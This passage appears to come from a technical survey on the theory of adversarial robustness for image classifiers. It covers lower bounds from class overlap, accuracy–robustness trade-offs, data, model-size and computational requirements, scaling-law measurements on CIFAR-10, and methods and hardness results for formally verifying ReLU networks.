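I would not treat the 6% figure as a realistic target for engineers. The hypothetical classifier is correct everywhere outside the chosen set and wrong everywhere inside it, which requires knowing the true labels. Prescott and colleagues say it may or may not be learnable. There is also no reason to expect a real network's errors to fall in a convenient half-space. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) therefore restricts its search to error sets that meet a condition on how uncertain the labels are.

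Measurements on small images may not hold at higher resolution. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) cites a proof that adversarial examples are avoidable only if the volume each class occupies shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows, at a rate that depends on the size of the attack. It describes this condition as stronger than what researchers usually expect of natural images. Enlarged digits avoid the problem because their extra pixels add no new detail, unlike those of a sharper photograph.

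### Limits from overlap between classes

Another way to prove a limit on robustness is to ask how often an attacker can make two classes look the same. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) distinguishes these limits, which hold for every classifier, from limits that depend on a classifier's existing errors.

Suppose a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a dog are at most 2ε apart. An attacker who can change each photograph by up to ε can turn both into the same picture, halfway between them. The classifier must give that picture one label, so it gets at least one of the two wrong. Suppose we pair as many such cats and dogs as possible, using each photograph once. If a share m of each class ends up in a pair, and the classes are equally common, every classifier errs on at least m/2 of the attacked photographs.

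Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) proved in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* that this limit is exact if the defender may choose any classifier. Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the least cost. Here the cost of matching two points, one from each distribution, is 0 if the attacker can make them identical and 1 otherwise.

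For two equally common Gaussian classes with standard deviation 1 in every direction and centres at μ and −μ, the lowest possible error under an ℓ2 attack of size up to ε is 1 − Φ(‖μ‖₂ − ε), as long as ε is no larger than ‖μ‖₂. If ‖μ‖₂ is 3, the best classifier misclassifies 0.13% of inputs without an attack, 2.3% when ε is 1 and 16% when ε is 2. When ε is 3, the attacker can make the classes indistinguishable, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

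Bhagoji and colleagues applied the method to MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The gap between the proven minimum error and the error of the best robust networks widened as the attacker's budget grew, most of all on CIFAR-10. Prescott and colleagues report that the method gives a minimum error close to zero for ℓ∞ attacks, so it hardly limits what a defender could achieve against them.

That result is weaker evidence for optimism than it sounds, because the calculation compares only images in the collection. A few thousand photographs may be far apart even if there are many close pairs among all possible photographs. Mahloujifar and colleagues similarly note that the work does not establish how the result for a sample relates to the result for the underlying source of images.

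### Must a robust classifier be less accurate?

Even if robust classifiers exist, they might have to be less accurate on ordinary inputs. Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks lose 7.6 percentage points of accuracy on average, as noted earlier, and the question is whether any training method could avoid this loss.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a simple data set on which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Each example has a label of +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of d weak features is drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and a mean of η times the label, where η is small. A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but averaging them removes most of the noise. With 3,072 weak features and η = 0.054, the average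 has the same sign as the label 99.9% of the time.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of 2η, or about 0.11, can barely change the strong feature but can shift every weak feature so that its mean is −η times the label. The weak features then have the same distribution as those of the other class, so a classifier that relies on their average is almost always wrong.

The conflict affects every classifier, including those that combine both kinds of feature. In natural data, the strong feature disagrees with the weak ones in about 5% of examples, and an accurate classifier must follow the weak ones. Under attack, they disagree in about 95% of examples, and following the weak ones gives the wrong answer. A classifier that follows the strong feature in these cases makes mistakes on natural data but is right under attack, where such cases are 19 times as common. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier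 with an ordinary error rate of δ has an accuracy under attack of at most 19δ. This limit is 19% for a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy and 76% for one with 96%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy both on natural data and under attack.

Bhagoji and colleagues found the same conflict in their Gaussian model, where the best classifier changes with the attacker's budget. If the noise is independent and equally large in every coordinate, an ℓ∞ attacker can cancel any coordinate whose class mean is smaller than the budget. The best robust classifier ignores such coordinates, although they are useful when there is no attack.

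These proofs show that accuracy and robustness can conflict, but not that they do for photographs. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that their example assumes that no classifier is both very accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues replied in 2020 that real image classes are well separated. If images from different classes are always more than 2ε apart, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest possible image is both perfectly accurate and robust to every change up to ε. The near-zero ℓ∞ limits from optimal transport support this for the images in the standard collections, though the same reservation about samples applies.

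Theorists are still working on both sides of the question. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that in one Gaussian setting, adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy by a fixed amount even with unlimited data, except in a special case where there is no loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep-learning theory, states the general result cautiously: on some distributions, every robust classifier must have lower accuracy.

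*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) questions whether the trade-off is fundamental and discusses Preetum Nakkiran's proposal that robustness conflicts with simplicity. On this view, a robust and accurate classifier may exist but be too complicated for the family of models that researchers train. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when there were few training examples, especially on MNIST, but reduced it with the full training sets. They suggest that networks get some of their accuracy from fragile features even where a robust alternative exists, so adversarial training removes those features before the network has learned to replace them. The loss of accuracy on photographs is well documented, but nobody has proved that it is necessary.

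## How much data, model size and computation does robust learning need?

Even if a robust classifier exists for a task, training has to find it with limited examples and computation. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), the reply by Yang and colleagues mentioned earlier, concludes that the conflict between accuracy and robustness is not intrinsic to image classification, which would mean that the obstacle is learning such a classifier.

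*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible reasons why attackers can fool every known classifier: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. Later work added a fifth possibility, that the networks are too small.

### Data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple task for which one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier but not a robust one. Each example has a label y, either +1 or −1, and equals yθ plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in each of the d coordinates, where θ is a fixed centre that the learner does not know. The centre has length √d, so its coordinates are typically about 1 in size, while σ may be as large as a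 small constant times the fourth root of d.

Given one example x with label y, the learner uses y times x as the weights of a linear classifier. These weights are mostly noise. On a new input, the noise in different coordinates largely cancels while the contributions of the centre add up. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, with high probability, this classifier errs at most 1% of the time. But an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can change the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The noise adds up in this sum instead of cancelling, so it greatly increases the change the attacker can make. Averaging y times x over n examples shrinks the noise by a factor of √n and removes most of that increase.

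Suppose d is 3,072, every coordinate of the centre is +1 or −1, σ is 4 and ε is 0.5. A classifier learned from one example typically misclassifies fewer than one in a thousand ordinary inputs, but about 98% of attacked ones. With ten examples, it misclassifies well under 1% of attacked inputs.

If σ grows with the fourth root of d, one example remains enough for ordinary accuracy, but the number needed for robustness grows as ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues proved that with fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, every learning algorithm has an expected error under attack close to 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

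In 2019 Yair Carmon and colleagues replied that most of the extra examples need no labels. In the example above, the classifier learned from one labelled example is right more than 99.9% of the time on ordinary inputs, so it can label the other nine itself. Prach and Lampert (2024) describe the same argument for networks in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*. An ordinary network's labels should be fairly accurate as long as nobody has tampered with the data. This reduces labelling, but someone still has to collect the images.

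The number of examples needed also depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second task in which every coordinate is +1 or −1, much as most pixels in MNIST digits are nearly black or white. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. A classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 needs only one example, because rounding undoes the attacker's small changes. On real MNIST digits, adding a rounding step gave nearly the best robustness then known against changes of up to 0.1. Photographs have many intermediate shades, so rounding would destroy much of the picture.

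Bubeck and colleagues proved that if a robust classifier exists, the number of examples needed to find one grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate classifiers, so squaring the number of candidates only doubles the number of examples. For the Gaussian task, this gives a number of examples proportional to d, though checking every candidate could take exponential time. They considered the result evidence that data is not the main obstacle.

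Prach and Lampert reached a bleaker conclusion with a task that has far more candidates. The task needs only 23 dimensions to defeat a learner with 50,000 examples. The first 22 coordinates are a random string of +1s and −1s, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each of the 4.2 million possible strings. The last coordinate is a tiny number whose sign is the label, so an ordinary learner is always right if it reads that sign. An attacker sets this number to zero, so a robust learner has to learn the rule. But 50,000 examples cover at most 1.2% of the strings and give no information about the labels of the rest. Averaged over all possible rules, any learner's accuracy under attack is below 51%, although a classifier that used the rule would be perfectly robust.

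The two results are compatible. With 4.2 million strings there are 2 to the power 4.2 million possible rules, and the logarithm of that number is in the millions. Whether robust learning needs a modest or an enormous amount of data therefore depends on how regular the robust features are, and those of real images are presumably much more regular than an arbitrary rule.

Prach and Lampert found a milder version of the same pattern in CIFAR-10. They ranked the 3,072 directions in which the images vary, starting with the largest variation. Removing the first 512 left only about 2% of the variation, yet an ordinary network trained on the rest still reached about 85% accuracy. When they kept the first 16 directions and the weak ones but removed those in between, ordinary accuracy was 86%, but accuracy under attack was only 35%. Much of the information that makes these photographs easy to classify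 is therefore too faint for a robust classifier to use.

### Learners that have to leave their own class

The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is a standard measure of how flexible a class of classifiers is. It is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane can separate three points in all eight ways if the points are not in a row, but there is no set of four points that they can separate in all sixteen ways, so their VC dimension is 3. In ordinary learning, a class is learnable from any source of data exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and the learner can choose the classifier in the class that makes the fewest errors on the training set.

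In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (2019), Omar Montasser, Steve Hanneke and Nathan Srebro proved that every class of finite VC dimension is robustly learnable, but that the learner may have to be improper, meaning that it outputs a classifier from outside the class. A proper learner, which must choose a classifier from the class, can fail no matter how much data it has.

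The counterexample is a class of classifiers with VC dimension at most 1. It uses 3m points whose neighbourhoods do not overlap, and the correct label is positive everywhere. Each classifier labels all the points correctly, but in the neighbourhoods of m of them it has a flaw, a spot that it labels negative. The class contains one classifier for every choice of those m points, and no two classifiers share a flaw. The data come from only 2m of the points, so the classifier whose flaws are near the other m points is perfectly robust on the data.

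A proper learner that has seen m of those 2m points can choose a classifier with no flaws near them. The classifier's m flaws must then lie near the 2m points the learner has not seen, and the learner cannot tell which of these the data include. On average, half of the flaws fall near points that the data include, which leaves a quarter of the data open to attack. Since the class contains such a construction for every m, no number of examples is enough for a proper learner. An improper learner can answer "positive everywhere", which is perfectly robust but not in the class.

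Adversarial training is a proper method, since it searches only among networks of a fixed design. The theorem shows that this strategy has no general guarantee, even with unlimited data and a perfect search. It gives no reason to think that the class of networks people actually train contains similar hidden flaws. The positive half of the result is also limited. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023), Montasser's thesis, notes that the improper method sometimes needs a number of examples exponential in the VC dimension.

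### Model size

A model with n adjustable numbers can usually fit n data points, just as n unknowns are usually enough to solve n equations. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting them smoothly takes about d times as many, where d is the number of input coordinates. Under their assumptions, any model with p parameters that fits n noisy data points has a Lipschitz constant of at least the order of

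√(nd / p).

A large Lipschitz constant means that, for some inputs, a small change has a large effect on the output. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 numbers each, so nd is about 1.5 × 10⁸. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a model with 50,000 parameters would need a Lipschitz constant of about 55 to fit the images. A model with 1.5 million parameters would need about 10, and one with 150 million would need about 1.

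The proof uses concentration of measure, the geometric effect behind the impossibility theorems in the previous section. Suppose the labels are coin flips between +1 and −1. On concentrated data, a function with Lipschitz constant L stays close to its average almost everywhere, so it can rarely reach both values. For at least one of the two labels, its chance of fitting a random example is at most about e^(−d/L²), and its chance of fitting all n examples is at most about e^(−nd/L²). With N candidate functions, the chance that any fits all n is at most N times that. A model with p parameters of limited size behaves like a collection of N functions, where log N is roughly p. A good fit is therefore likely only if p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

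Bubeck and Sellke also showed that the law can hardly be improved when the Lipschitz constant is small. A model can fit the data by placing a smooth bump on each of the n training points. Each bump needs d numbers for the point and one for its label, so n(d + 1) parameters are enough.

The law has three assumptions. The inputs must concentrate, or be a mixture of groups that do. The parameters must not be astronomically large, and small changes to them must change the function only slightly. The labels must contain noise, and the model must fit them more closely than a model that predicted everything except the noise. As Bubeck and Sellke acknowledge, the law does not apply to a model whose training stops before it starts fitting the noise. The law still applies to a small network made by compressing a large robust one.

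The bound depends heavily on the first assumption, which may not hold for photographs. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped it and obtained a weaker bound of order √(n/p), under which about one parameter per image could be enough. They point out that a model with about a million parameters, 150 times fewer than nd, can robustly fit CIFAR-10. One explanation is that photographs vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways; if d were about 20 instead, nd would be about a million.

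Bubeck and Sellke made a similar adjustment in a comparison they called highly speculative. For MNIST, they guessed an effective dimension d between 15 and 150, which gives a requirement of 10⁶ to 10⁷ parameters. The networks that Mądry and colleagues trained became robust somewhere between 2 × 10⁵ and 3 × 10⁶ parameters. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimated a requirement of 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, well above the 10⁸ to 10⁹ in the robust networks of the time. Because d can be chosen so freely, the law is more reliable as evidence that robustness takes extra parameters than as an estimate of how many.

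Wu and colleagues also proved that, for n training examples of dimension d, the Lipschitz constant is at least of order n^(1/d), however many parameters the model has. This bound matters only if n is exponential in d. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of dimension 3,072, so n^(1/d) is about 1.004 and the bound has no practical effect.

The original conjecture, by Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj, was about two-layer networks with weights of any size, which the 2021 proof did not cover. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved it up to a logarithmic factor for ReLU networks, whose functions consist of flat pieces joined at creases. Creases in different places cannot cancel each other out, so a function with a small Lipschitz constant can have only gentle creases, however large the network's weights are. Bubeck and Sellke had already shown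 that the law fails for three-layer networks with unlimited weights.

The 2021 law is about predicting numbers rather than classes. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes an extension to the losses commonly used to train classifiers. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) finds that classifiers, too, need on the order of nd parameters to combine low training error with stable, confident predictions.

All of these results show that a certain size is necessary, but not that it is sufficient. Prach and Lampert trained networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 that fitted the CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly, with certificates for ℓ2 changes as large as 1. The same networks did much worse on test images at every size of change. Prach and Lampert concluded that capacity is not currently the limiting factor, although larger training sets would eventually require larger models.

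### Computation

Even with enough data and a large enough model, a learner may be unable to find the robust classifier in reasonable time. Bubeck and colleagues proved this for learners that use statistical queries. Such a learner chooses a quantity and receives its average over the data, with a small error, instead of seeing individual examples. Most standard training methods, including gradient descent, fit this description.

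In one classification task, the data look like Gaussian noise in all but a few hidden directions. Along those directions the two classes are far apart, but their distributions resemble a Gaussian so closely that averages reveal almost nothing about the directions. A classifier that uses the hidden directions is robust to large changes in the input. A simple linear classifier also separates the classes and is easy to learn, but it is not robust. A statistical-query learner needs a number of queries exponential in the data's dimension d to learn a classifier that is robust even to small changes.

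This result requires no unproved assumption. Other kinds of algorithm might do better, but Bubeck and colleagues thought this unlikely. In 2018, the only known tasks where a fast algorithm avoided an exponential limit of this kind involved solving linear equations in finite number systems.

Results based on cryptography cover every fast algorithm, but they assume that some problem is hard. Bubeck, Lee, Price and Razenshteyn built a task from a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random string into a longer one that no fast algorithm can distinguish from a random one. Examples in one class are a 0 followed by the generator's output, and those in the other are a 1 followed by a random string. The first digit shows the class, but once the attacker sets it to 0, the learner has to tell the generator's output from random strings, which the generator is designed to make infeasible.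 This generator also has a trapdoor, a secret that makes the distinction easy for anyone who knows it, so a fast robust classifier does exist.

That classifier could cope with only a fixed number of changed digits, and the task relied on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) improved on both points in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*. They added an error-correcting code, which stores information redundantly so that errors can be repaired, and their classifier tolerates changes to one eighth of the digits. They assumed only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. They also constructed tasks for which robust classifiers exist but are all too slow to use.

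These tasks are artificial, and Degwekar and colleagues gave a reason to doubt that natural ones resemble them. They proved the converse result that any task with a fast robust classifier that is hard to learn can be turned into a one-way function. If recognising photographs were such a task, photographs could be used to build encryption, which they thought would be very surprising. Their optimistic reading is that robust classifiers for natural tasks can be found efficiently, but researchers have not yet discovered the right algorithm. However, the converse counts a task as hard only if a single efficient attacker defeats every efficient learner, so a task that is hard in some weaker sense might yield no cryptography.

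Computational hardness can also help the defender. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) constructs a classifier that has adversarial examples, but an attacker with limited computing power is much less likely to find them than one with unlimited power. Such a guarantee would resemble those in cryptography, where a code is secure because breaking it takes too long.

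### Do the hardness assumptions still hold?

In late 2026, AI systems overturned or weakened several long-standing beliefs about which problems are hard, so these results need checking against the news. The belief that one-way functions exist is the safest. Nobody has proved it, but Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Identify ‘Master Problem’ Underlying All Cryptography* (2022) explains that secure cryptography would be impossible without them, and no result since has ruled them out.

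In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs that the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long any algorithm must take to solve certain logic problems, is false. Their AI systems produced the proofs, which include versions that a computer can check. The robust-learning results above do not use the hypothesis. According to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*, the refutation does not directly break existing encryption.

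Attacks on lattice problems are a closer concern, because Degwekar and colleagues based one of their tasks on either learning parity with noise or learning with errors, and learning with errors is a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves some lattice problems faster than earlier methods when the keys are far larger than anyone uses. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that running it would take a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a co-author of the 2019 paper with Degwekar, told NPR that the attack was "very, very theoretical."

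The attack applies to structured lattices, which have extra regularity that makes encryption faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its three other papers increase its confidence in unstructured lattices. The standard form of learning with errors uses unstructured lattices, so the assumption that it is hard is, if anything, slightly better supported than before. The papers are about lattices and do not affect learning parity with noise.

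The hardness of factoring is the least secure of the assumptions, since a large quantum computer could factor quickly. In early December US agencies and technology companies urged everyone to move to encryption that resists quantum computers. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (2026) attributes the warnings to unpublished advances at OpenAI and Anthropic. If factoring turned out to be easy, the argument that the earlier task of Bubeck, Lee, Price and Razenshteyn is hard would fail, but the version based on one-way functions would survive. If no one-way functions existed, the converse proved by Degwekar and colleagues implies that no task with a fast robust classifier would be hard to learn in their sense.

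### What the measurements show

Experiments on CIFAR-10 suggest that data is a tighter constraint than model size. Prach and Lampert trained networks on subsets of different sizes, using the same total training computation. Each doubling of the data raised certified robust accuracy by about five percentage points, for ℓ2 changes of up to 36/255. Extra computation without extra data helped much less. To check that the design of robust networks was not the constraint, they built a single architecture that reached either 93.2% ordinary accuracy or 61.7% certified accuracy, depending on the training loss.

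If each doubling of the training data added five points, raising accuracy from 61.7% to 90% would take nearly six doublings, or about 2.5 million images. This estimate is probably too low because each doubling adds less as accuracy rises, as the MNIST results show. Generated images can supply some of the extra data. Brau and colleagues report that using them raises certified accuracy by up to eight points in some cases.

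For accuracy under attack, the most thorough study is by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They adversarially trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss. With perfect generated images it is

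A / N^α + B / D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow, but E remains however large both become.

According to the formula, earlier researchers had used networks that were too large for their data. A network with 79 million parameters scored 71.59% under attack, about one point more than the previous record holder, which had 267 million parameters and used the same amount of computation. A run with more computation, over 10²¹ arithmetic operations, produced the RobustBench leader described earlier, which scored 73.71%.

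The law of robustness applies only to models that fit the noise in their training labels, and a network that sees each image once or twice presumably does not, so this result need not contradict the law. If the law did apply, a robust network would need about nd parameters. For 300 million generated images, that is about 10¹², thousands of times the size of these networks.

The formula also predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, and that getting close to this level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ operations. That is roughly a billion times the computation used in the record run, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. An extrapolation over nine orders of magnitude could easily be wrong, and a better training algorithm would change it. But the record has not improved in the two years since, which fits the prediction that small increases in scale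 raise accuracy only slightly.

Part of the 90% ceiling may come from the threat model rather than the networks. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that the best network misclassified. Assuming people would classify all the other images correctly, their average accuracy is 90.46%, almost exactly the predicted ceiling. The team judged that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed the original object, and some clearly showed a different one. Evidently, an attack on a robust network can change what some images show even within an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Without those 727 images, the network's accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. Three people from one laboratory are a small sample, but the result suggests that a classifier could get a perfect score on this benchmark only by giving some answers that people would consider wrong.

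## Can a computer prove that a finished network is stable?

A trained network is a fixed function, so whether it predicts the same class throughout a small region of inputs is a mathematical question with a definite answer. A verifier subtracts each other class's score from the correct class's score and looks for the lowest difference in that region. If this difference is above zero, no allowed change to the input alters the predicted class. Most research covers networks built from ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise.

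### Interval bounds on a tiny network

Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden units and one output y:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), y = 1 − h₁ − h₂.

The attacker may set each input anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and the task is to prove that y stays above 0.7. At most one hidden unit is positive at a time, so y equals 1 − |x₁ − x₂|, which lies between 0.8 and 1. Nobody can spot such a shortcut in a network with millions of units, so verifiers need a mechanical method.

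The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which computes lower and upper bounds for every number in the network, layer by layer. Here x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 0.2. The output y therefore lies between 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6 and 1. This range is correct but too wide to prove that y stays above 0.7. The output could be 0.6 only if h₁ and h₂ were both 0.2, which is impossible because x₁ would have to be both larger and smaller than x₂.

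A whole layer works in the same way. If each input lies within a distance rᵢ of a centre cᵢ, and the layer has weights W and constants b, then its outputs lie within |W|r of Wc + b. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice. But Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) explain in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that the resulting box grows with every layer, so for a deep network it can be far larger than the true set of outputs.

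### Linear bounds

Much of the error comes from treating h₁ and h₂ as unrelated, although both depend on x₁ − x₂. A method called CROWN, from 2018, keeps track of that dependence by bounding each unit with straight lines. When z lies between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU(z) is never above the line z/2 + 0.1, which joins the two ends of its graph. Substituting this line for both units gives

y ≥ 1 − [(x₁ − x₂)/2 + 0.1] − [(x₂ − x₁)/2 + 0.1] = 0.8.

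CROWN bounds each ReLU unit between two straight lines. If the unit's input z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l), and any line αz with α between 0 and 1 can serve as the lower one. If the range lies entirely on one side of zero, the unit is already linear there and needs no approximation. CROWN substitutes these lines layer by layer from the output back to the inputs, which gives a linear function of the inputs whose lowest value is easy to find. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes of the lower lines to tighten the bound.

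Linear bounds are not always exact. Suppose the network has a third input, x₃, in the same range, with a pair of hidden units for each pair of inputs, so that

y = 1 − |x₁ − x₂| − |x₁ − x₃| − |x₂ − x₃|.

The three differences add up to twice the gap between the largest and smallest input. That sum is at most 0.4, so y is never below 0.6. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −0.2. The linear method gives 0.4 because it allows all three differences to reach 0.2 at once, so it cannot prove that y stays above 0.5.

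Choosing better lines would not help. When all three inputs are 0.5, every hidden unit receives zero, but the upper lines allow each of the six units to output 0.1. Even the smallest convex region (one without dents) that contains each unit's graph allows this. Only a constraint that links several units can exclude these outputs. Hadi Salman and colleagues called this limit the convex relaxation barrier in 2019. They computed the best bounds that any method of this kind could reach on trained image classifiers, and a large gap remained between what those bounds could prove and what attacks could break.

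### Branch and bound

A verifier can avoid the approximation by checking cases separately. In the two-input network, if x₁ is at least x₂, then h₁ is x₁ − x₂ and h₂ is zero, so even interval arithmetic shows that y is at least 0.8. The case where x₂ is larger gives the same bound. The two cases cover every allowed input, which proves that y stays above 0.7. The three-input network needs six cases, one for each way of ordering the inputs by size.

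Branch and bound automates this. The verifier computes a bound for the whole region, and if the bound is not good enough, it picks a hidden unit whose input could be positive or negative and splits the problem into those two cases. It drops each case that it can prove and splits the others again. It stops early if it finds a counterexample. Otherwise it still finishes eventually, because once every unit has a fixed sign, the network is linear and its lowest value can be computed exactly.

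With k undecided units there can be up to 2ᵏ cases, which is more than 10¹⁸ for 60 units. Tight bounds help because they settle many cases at once. β-CROWN includes the assumption made at each split in its linear bounds. Some verifiers also add cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that can link several units and so get past the convex barrier. For small networks, a general optimisation program can instead handle the whole problem, using a yes-or-no variable for each undecided unit.

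The number of undecided units depends on how the network is written as well as on what it computes. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen built a tool called ReluSplitter that rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more undecided units. This doesn't change whether the property holds, but it makes the property harder to prove.

### Why no known method is always fast

The three-input network is a small instance of a hard problem called MAX-CUT. The problem is to divide the towns on a road map into two groups so that as many roads as possible run between the groups. Nobody knows a fast algorithm that always solves it. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) describes how to turn the problem into a network. Each town becomes an input between 0 and 1, and each road becomes a pair of ReLU units that compute the difference between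 its two towns' inputs. The output is the sum of these differences.

With the other inputs fixed, any one input can be moved to at least one of 0 and 1 without lowering the sum. The highest output therefore occurs when every input is 0 or 1, and it equals the largest possible number of roads between the two groups. A verifier that could quickly determine whether the output ever exceeds a given number would also solve MAX-CUT quickly. The three-input network corresponds to three towns, all joined to one another. At most two of the three roads can run between groups. If the inputs differ by at most 0.2, the sum is at most 0.4.

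In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced a verifier called Reluplex and proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists for a ReLU network is NP-complete. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that they translated 3-SAT, a standard problem about satisfying logical formulas, into a question about a ReLU network. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, but an algorithm that always found one in polynomial time could be used to solve every other problem in the class NP in polynomial time. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that verification is this hard even with one hidden layer and a single output.

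These results are about the worst case, and trained networks may be easier. Soltanalian showed that the hard cases do not depend on precisely chosen weights, because a little random noise does not make them easy. The proof starts from logical formulas with m clauses that are either fully satisfiable or leave at least a tenth of their clauses unsatisfied. It translates them into networks whose highest output differs between the two cases by an amount proportional to m. Noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 in every weight moves the output by less than this, so the chance that it changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8). An exact verifier that was fast on average over the noise, for every starting network, would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for NP-complete problems. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

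Verification can be even harder for other kinds of network. According to *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023), verifying networks that store numbers with only a few bits is PSPACE-hard, which researchers believe is harder than NP-complete. For some networks that process graphs, no algorithm can answer the question in every case.

### Few inputs, and the failed hypothesis

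A network with few inputs is easier to verify. Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, proved that for networks with one hidden layer, verification time grows only polynomially with the number of units if everything else stays fixed. Their algorithm divides the input space into regions where the network is linear and checks each one. But the exponent of the polynomial grows with the number of inputs. With 1,000 hidden units, there are up to about 500,000 regions for two inputs and 2.7 × 10²³ for ten.

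A much better algorithm might take, say, 2ᵈ × n² steps for d inputs and n hidden units, or about 10⁹ steps for the ten-input case. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives strong evidence that no algorithm exists in which the power of n does not depend on d. It shows that the problem is W[1]-hard, so such an algorithm would lead to algorithms of the same type for a large family of apparently difficult problems.

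They also gave a finer bound, under which checking every region is close to the best possible method because the power of n must grow in proportion to d. A similar bound applied to the number of layers in networks with a fixed number of inputs. Both bounds assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI and Anthropic refuted in October 2026. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) states the hypothesis as the claim that, for some constant c > 0, no deterministic algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in about 2^(cn) steps.

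The finer bounds are therefore no longer supported, although nobody has disproved them. For example, there may be an algorithm whose running time is n raised to a power that grows like the square root of d. With 100 inputs, that power would be about 10 instead of 100.

NP-completeness still holds because it never depended on the exponential time hypothesis. The new algorithm for 3-SAT is faster than exponential but, as Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* explains, still not polynomial. W[1]-hardness also still holds, but it is now weaker evidence that a problem is difficult. *On W[1]-Hardness as Evidence for Intractability* explains that a fast algorithm for W[1]-hard problems would have contradicted the hypothesis, but this argument no longer applies. Researchers are already looking for replacements. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) argues that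 the Satisfiability Hypothesis, an older conjecture from 1990, remains plausible and can support similar lower bounds.

### Training a network so that it can be verified

Researchers can also train networks to be easier to verify. Adversarial training, as the first section explained, minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, whereas certified training minimises an upper bound. For each training image, the program computes interval bounds on the scores, combines the lower bound for the correct class with the upper bounds for all other classes, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on this pessimistic combination. Because the true worst-case loss cannot exceed the resulting bound, reducing that bound far enough guarantees robustness on that image.

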